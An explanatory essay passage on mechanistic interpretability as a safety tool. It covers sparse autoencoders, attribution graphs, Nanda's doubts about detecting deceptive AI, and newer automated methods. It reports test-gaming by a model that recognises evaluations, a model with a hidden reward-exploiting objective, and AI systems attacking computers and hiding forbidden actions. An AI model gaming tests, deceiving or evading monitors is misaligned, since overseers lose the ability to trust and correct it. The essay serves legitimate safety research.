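In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, the neurons' activations are (−0.5, 0.87) when feature B is present. A dictionary that contains the directions for A, B and C rebuilds this with B alone, at strength 1. With λ at 0.1, the loss is about 0.1. If the dictionary contains only A and C, no combination of them helps, because both point away from B. The best reconstruction is zero, and the loss is about 1. Adding B to the dictionary therefore lowers the loss by about 0.9 each time B appears. But if B appears once in a million tokens, the average reduction per token is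 less than one millionth, and training gains almost nothing by giving B a dictionary entry. Sparse autoencoders are thus most likely to miss rare features, which may include the ones an auditor needs to find.

### How complete are the lists?

Anthropic first reported results from this method on a language model in 2023. The model had a single layer with 512 neurons, and the researchers focused on a dictionary eight times that size. In 2024 they applied the method to activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many features were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. The share of dead features rose from about 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary to 65 per cent in the largest, which left roughly 12 million in use.

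The researchers studied only one point in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and they had good evidence that they had found far from all the features there. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* roughly estimates how many features there might be. Some theory and experiments indicate that the number of things a model can represent grows with the square of its width, which is the number of values in the channel that carries information between layers. If Claude 3 Sonnet were as wide as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it might have about 67 million features at that point.

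The 2026 work on neurons could make it easier to list all of a model's units. Anyone can list a model's neurons, so if neurons are the right units after all, that list is already complete. Researchers would still have to understand each neuron and how they work together.

### How well do people understand the features on the list?

Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it most strongly. One of the best-known features from 2024 responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when Anthropic amplified it, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that such names give a false sense of security, because this one describes only the feature's strongest activations, and most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

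Arithmetic is a good place to check labels, because researchers can run every two-digit addition through a model and see exactly when each feature is active. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given features based on ordinary text. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They ask how much worse the errors must be for features that represent dozens of gradations of refusal, where nobody can check every case.

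Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Instead, several features each covered some of the contexts, and bigger dictionaries divided the contexts among more features. Someone who switched off one of these features might believe they had removed the behaviour everywhere, when it was gone from only a few contexts.

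Goodfire's 2026 audits of neurons are more encouraging, although its descriptions still missed part of what the neurons do. A description can be right about what a neuron usually does but wrong about a rare input, and a claim about "every input" has to hold for rare inputs too.

### Tracing a single answer

A list of features does not explain how a model uses them. In 2025 Anthropic's team introduced attribution graphs, diagrams that show how some features led to others as a model produced a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs in several steps.

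First they train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitates how the model's neurons transform their input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes the activations at one point. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to all the layers after it. Its loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty for using many features. They then replace the neurons with these features to get a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest tokens.

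Half is too low for studying any given answer, so for each prompt they add error terms to supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct. They also copy and hold fixed the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The patched replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error terms.

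With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the earlier feature's activation times the weight between them. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 2 to the total input of the later feature. These products are the arrows in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph to the parts that most influence the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and errors while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

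The graph describes the replacement model, and the original model might reach the same answer in another way. The last step is therefore to suppress or boost groups of features in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence or might first work out that the state is Texas.

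In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas group and the capital group both promote "Austin". A weaker route also leads directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Dallas features. This weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it answered with words that were not capitals. They also ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they put these in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and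 Austin would not explain. Some swaps with places that are not American states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because the new features fit the circuit less well.

### Rhymes and sums

The team gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the team had expected the model to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

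But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model sometimes does not plan or the dictionary lacked the right features. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) adds that the original work gives no figure for how strong the interventions were. The result may also not carry over to other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), open models started the second line of a couplet with little planning. They searched for the rhyme only towards the end of that line, when features for "near the end of a line" directed their attention back to the first line.

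To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other determines that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. In this small but clear case, looking inside the model corrected what it said about itself. Some interventions also gave odd results. For example, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" produced 91, but the simple explanation would predict 92.

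### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, though checking it takes more time. Each graph explains one answer, so a thousand answers would take one person six months to a year of full-time work.

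The largest gap is attention. The method copies the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because of features that mark B as an option, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct. They found many cases where this gap makes the graphs "essentially useless".

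Error terms make the model's behavior hard to explain on unusual inputs. In one test, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for a malicious program, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Dictionaries are trained on ordinary text and do worst on strange prompts, but those prompts are the reason to want a claim about every input.

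When Ameisen and colleagues altered the same features in the graphs and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

The team also deliberately gave up generality when it turned to attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain that they studied such graphs mainly to avoid interference weights, which are useless connections between features. They regard these weights, which Turner and colleagues later studied in a small language model, as a central obstacle to claims about a model as a whole. The most detailed evidence from 2025 therefore explains particular answers and falls far short of supporting a claim that holds "for every input".

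### Can harm go unrecognised?

Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features would fail if a model could do harm through features that look innocent. The model with a hidden objective provides some evidence in both directions. Features for reward models' errors were active in all 100 of the short dialogues that Lindsey and colleagues tried, as an auditor would hope. But when the model recommended chocolate for a soup, most of the influence came from other pathways, including ordinary cooking features. Suppressing the suspicious features changed its answer to "vegetables", so they did matter, but an auditor who looked only for them would have missed the stronger cause.

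A model can also go wrong because a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A familiar name can suppress them even when the model lacks the answer, and the model then makes something up. Attribution graphs leave out inactive features like these unless researchers already suspect which ones to include.

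Lindsey and colleagues see "a very significant likelihood" that an audit using their method would miss the computation that matters for safety, and they think an audit that finds no problems should reassure people only slightly. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that an audit detects a dangerous model a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 per cent to about 7.7 per cent.

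### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He explained why he had changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had written that looking inside models might let developers systematically block jailbreaks, the tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, and find out what dangerous knowledge a model contains.

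Nanda rejects the argument that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts, so people have to read them. He agrees that judging a model by its outputs is unreliable, but says that people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard. Current tools miss some features and misread others, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is doing to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would be among the cleaner mechanisms, but he can't be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

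His hardest question is how anyone could prove that something is absent from a model. Researchers who find no circuit for deception might have overlooked one, and he does not know whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent to be safe. He suggests a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and he doubts that any existing method, inside or outside the model, will reach it for superintelligent systems.

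To get round the problem, one commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that explanations so far account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda objected that the understood part might not be safe either. A sparse autoencoder's features may not quite mean what people think, and their exact strengths can carry information that the labels omit. Many pieces that make sense separately might also combine in ways nobody foresaw. He allowed that a stricter definition of understanding might answer these objections.

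Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth investing in, as one layer of defence among several. Probes that look for known warning signs take little enough compute to run all the time, and can trigger slower checks when they find something. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Researchers could also alter a model's internal representation of whether it is being tested, which would make ordinary tests harder to game. When a model does something strange, researchers can look inside it for possible explanations, then check them by other means. He is more hopeful about showing that a model is misaligned than about showing that it isn't. But according to the podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how his team later changed its strategy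 to reflect this view.

He did not feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might achieve, including by inspecting every feature in detail. This exception to his forecast has become more important since he made it. Using AI systems this way would remove the limit on human hours, but the dictionaries would still have gaps, and people would have to trust the systems doing the inspecting.

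Another commenter on Nanda's post argued that safety might not require a complete list of features. On this view, a nearly aligned AI will either hide its goals or help people align its successors better, and interpretability only has to show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. The commenter acknowledged that the problem could become hard if some further assumptions fail. Such a measure of deception could work with many features missing, but it would still depend on the deception features being labeled correctly.

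## Whether a human must be the one who understands

In *Interpretability Dreams*, written shortly after GPT-4 had produced explanations for neurons in GPT-2, Olah considered using AI systems to inspect neural networks. He thought there was a significant chance that this approach, called automated interpretability, would prove very important. AI seemed to be improving exponentially, and interpretability might best keep up by making use of those improvements. He still wanted researchers to try for a version of interpretability that relies only on human analysis, if one is possible.

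### Why an AI explainer needs checking too

His main reason is that developers would have to trust the model doing the explaining. Suppose they worry that model A is deceptive, so they ask model B to explain A's features. They would then need to know whether B is honest and competent, and B is another neural network whose workings nobody fully understands. A third model could check B, but then the developers would have to trust that model.

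Olah expected that there were clever ways around this objection, but feared that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. For example, developers might trust B because it had passed their usual behavioural tests. If those tests cannot detect deception, both A and B could pass them, and B's reassuring report on A would be worthless.

If behavioural tests and an AI explainer each miss one dangerous model in ten, and they fail independently, only one dangerous model in a hundred gets past both. If they always miss the same models, one in ten gets through and the explainer adds no protection. Human analysts who missed half of all dangerous models would then be more useful than the explainer, provided their mistakes were unrelated to those of the tests, because only one in twenty would get through. The strength of Olah's argument depends on how much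 these failures would overlap, and he gives no estimate of that.

He also has an aesthetic reason, which he keeps separate. The four colour theorem states that four colours can colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Its proof relies on computers, and Olah writes that humans cannot understand it, which many people find unaesthetic. He and some colleagues react similarly to automated interpretability. This preference has no bearing on whether a model is safe, but it matters a good deal to him. In a 2019 comment on Hubinger's post, he wrote that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism".

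Olah concedes that human analysis may well not be enough. If full automation is the best path, he writes, "we'll gladly embrace it". He also sees a possible middle ground in AI-assisted interpretability, where AI speeds up the research but humans still verify the important parts. This should work well when a claim is much easier to check than to discover. For example, a person can quickly test whether a feature responds to numbers ending in 6. Verifying that nothing in a model supports deception is much harder, because it means going through the whole model again.

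### Whether people could keep up

Amodei suggests in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Labeling them all at one minute each would take one person more than 8,000 years of full-time work. Wiblin puts the number of researchers in the field in the hundreds, but even 500 people would need about 17 years. Anthropic already uses an AI system to work out what features mean, and Amodei expects that the company will have to automate the search for circuits too.

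In 2023, Olah hoped that people would not have to read the features one by one. In image networks, features often form families, such as curve detectors that differ only in orientation, and the weights between families follow the same pattern. Some language models have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. If a model had one for each of 1,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, a person could understand all 20,000 neurons by learning one rule, the list of tokens and the list of languages.

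He also hoped to find larger structures. One essay in the Circuits thread compares the early work to studying tiny veins, while anatomists also study hearts and respiratory systems. There were some signs of larger structures. In networks whose designers had split some layers into branches, similar neurons gathered in the same branch, and a small experiment found much the same organisation in a network without branches. But nearly all of Olah's examples come from image networks. He thought superposition was hiding similar structure in language models and expected researchers to find it once they could undo superposition.

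### Crisp concepts and alien ones

Even a well-organised model might use concepts that people cannot grasp. Hubinger's post describes a curve Olah liked to draw of how interpretable models are as they get stronger. Simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Interpretability then falls, because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. It rises again as models improve and their concepts become crisper, and it peaks around human level. Beyond that, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

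A commenter asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, would fall on this curve. Olah warned that his answer was "wild speculation", but he thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack. He said this is true even of ordinary image networks, from which he had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He therefore pictured the far side of the peak as a slope, where abstractions become harder to understand but remain very useful to anyone who masters them. The chess grandmasters' mixed success with AlphaZero's concepts is at least compatible with this picture.

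There was little evidence for the rising part of the curve. Hubinger's post mentions one comparison, that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. But the two networks also differ in design. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 was far more interpretable at the same size, which suggests that design could matter a great deal. Even his smaller versions did not have confused concepts.

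In his review of the post, Filan raised a different problem, which is that people may be unable to recover even familiar concepts from a network. Humans easily understand one another's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. A model at the peak of Olah's curve could present the same difficulty. Researchers can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a brain, as Amodei points out when he invites neuroscientists into the field. But even the simplest circuits have a long tail of unexplained weights, which suggests that good access is not enough.

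Hubinger thought that interpretability would be useful up to and including human-level AI, though perhaps not far beyond. He also suggested that the curve falls at the end only because Olah was imagining a human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, such as a person working with AI assistants, interpretability might keep rising or level off at some high level. But this brings back the problem of trust, because the assistants would have to either translate alien concepts for the person, who could not easily check the translation, or judge the concepts on their own.

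Olah was optimistic partly because of the field's record. He wrote that in 2013 nobody expected so much progress on understanding image networks, and many people thought it was impossible. He accepted that the approach might still fail on models that are very large, use language or make plans.

### The 2027 target and the case for partial understanding

Amodei's essay describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Eventually, he wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan very likely to reveal a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model,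 train it further to fix the problem, and scan it again.

He would bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. To gain time, he proposed that more researchers join the field and that the United States restrict exports of AI chips to China. The restrictions might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. By his own dates, though, even two extra years would not quite be enough time to develop the scan.

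Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also felt the pressure of rapid AI progress but drew a different conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose problems that suit their skills and matter for making advanced AI go well, and they measure progress with "proxy tasks". A good proxy task has a clear result, and success at it should make researchers more confident that they are approaching the real goal.

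Working with sparse autoencoders had persuaded the team that they needed such tasks. They spent much of 2024 on the method and judged their progress mainly by how accurately it rebuilt activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team didn't know how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned more from concrete tests. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and testing showed that this was largely false.

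Their main example of what partial understanding can do is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. While the model ran, Lindsey's team subtracted a "steering vector", a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. According to the summary of a talk by Nanda, this simple technique worked better than more complex methods.

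The researchers needed to find one concept in the model but did not need to explain how the model computes it. But 8 per cent may not be the true rate either, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and might also have disturbed other parts of the model's behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team accepts that more ambitious work might succeed with enough time and does not want it to stop.

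One commenter on the post objected that researchers can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin choosing projects by their predicted usefulness. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. A third, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought its disappointing results were "entirely foreseeable" and blamed "genius worship" of Olah.

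*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically to judging methods that look inside a model solely against methods that do not. It argues that looking inside takes extra effort, so under that standard the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. The evaluation-awareness case partly answers this objection, because the ordinary test had stopped working and Anthropic used the model's activations to repair it.

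In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes changing what the human has to understand. Experts in a field such as medicine would question a model, receive explanations in the terms of their own field and order specific corrections, without knowing how AI systems work internally. A doctor may be the best person to spot bad medical reasoning. But the doctor could not tell whether the explanation matched the model's actual reasoning, so someone else would have to check the system that produced it.

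### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's team moved further towards automated interpretability in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. It uses two further language models. A "verbalizer" turns an activation h into a text t, and a "reconstructor" turns the text back into an activation ĥ:

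h → t → ĥ.

According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, researchers run a large amount of text through the model they want to study and collect many of its activations. They then train the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to make the reconstructed activation ĥ as similar as possible to the original h. At first the descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions are inaccurate, but both improve during training. This method produces descriptions directly, whereas someone still has to label the features a sparse autoencoder produces.

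The reconstructor receives only the text, so if it rebuilds the activation well, the text must carry a good deal of information about that activation. But a high reconstruction score doesn't show that every statement in the text is true. The verbalizer might add details that make little difference to the score. The two models might also come to use some words in an unusual way, since the text only has to work for the reconstructor.

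*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the method and explains why it is hard to call a description wrong. If the model is reading a baking recipe and the verbalizer describes a text about dogs, the description is probably not a true account of the computation. But nobody can rule out that the model was somehow representing dogs, so the post calls such a description "implausible" rather than "false". *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the method more harshly. It warns that the verbalizer can hallucinate the thinking researchers want to monitor, and that researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

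A person therefore still has to judge whether a description makes sense and look for independent evidence, for instance by changing the activation and seeing whether the model behaves as the description predicts. Olah's worry about trust applies here because the verbalizer is itself a language model. Its descriptions are much easier to read than an attribution graph, but they don't give the reader a chain of weights to check.

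### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July, also produces words but does not need a second language model to write them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the work by comparing language models with the human brain. People are unaware of most of what their brains do, but they can describe some of it, control it and use it in deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's researchers looked for something similar in language models, beginning with representations that a model can put into words. They found that these representations also had the other properties they associate with a global workspace.

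A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each of which gives the change in one output for a small change in one input. The lens uses these slopes to estimate how the activations at a given layer influence what the model goes on to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the original version averages the tables from a large number of token positions and gives each position equal weight:

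J̄ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n.

Each layer has one fixed table, J̄, which researchers apply to the layer's activations to read out a set of words. These words are not simply repeated from the input, nor are they predictions of the next token. For example, while a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" even though the model never writes it.

Averaging keeps the lens simple but makes it sensitive to noise. Suppose the slope between one activation and the word "Texas" is 2 at one position and 4 at another, for an average of 3. If a third, noisy position has a slope of −30, the average becomes −8, and the activation counts as evidence against "Texas". Ayonrinde and Lindsey reduce this problem by sorting activations into clusters and computing a separate table for each cluster. They combine the tables using learned weights, which mostly discard the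 clusters that give poor results, and they also filter out words that appear for no good reason. In their tests, the improved lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Such tests are easiest to run on problems where researchers already know the likely intermediate step. In a real investigation they do not know it, and a person has to decide what the lens's words mean together. If the lens shows "test" and "fake", the model may have recognised that it is in a test, or it may just be reading about one. The lens may also miss the alien concepts Olah expected in very strong models, because it can show only concepts that have a word. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, adds that the findings do not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

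By November the lens was part of a workflow close to Olah's middle ground. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for safety work. The choices were based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions and lens readouts. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. People can check results like these without trusting the agent's reasons for choosing a neuron.

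### The change of priorities in December 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

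One reason is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Segerie argued in 2023 that written reasoning would be easier to monitor than activations. These findings weaken his case and make it more urgent to develop monitors that read activations.

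Lindsey also points to a growing need for investigations. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such incidents, investigators often have to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove the decision. The team also wants to anticipate how Anthropic's training will affect its models' alignment.

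The new priorities resemble those Nanda's team adopted a year earlier. They come four weeks before 2027, Amodei's target year for detecting most model problems. But Lindsey wrote the update, so it is not evidence that Olah has changed his mind. In 2025 Olah was still studying interference weights, an obstacle to explaining a model as a whole. Amodei wrote that year that Olah was fond of saying generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

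People will probably have different roles in monitoring and in investigations. Nobody can read every activation while a model is being trained or used, so most monitoring has to run automatically, with people examining the cases it flags. An investigation covers far fewer events, and Lindsey wants it to support "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment", which requires an explanation that people can understand.
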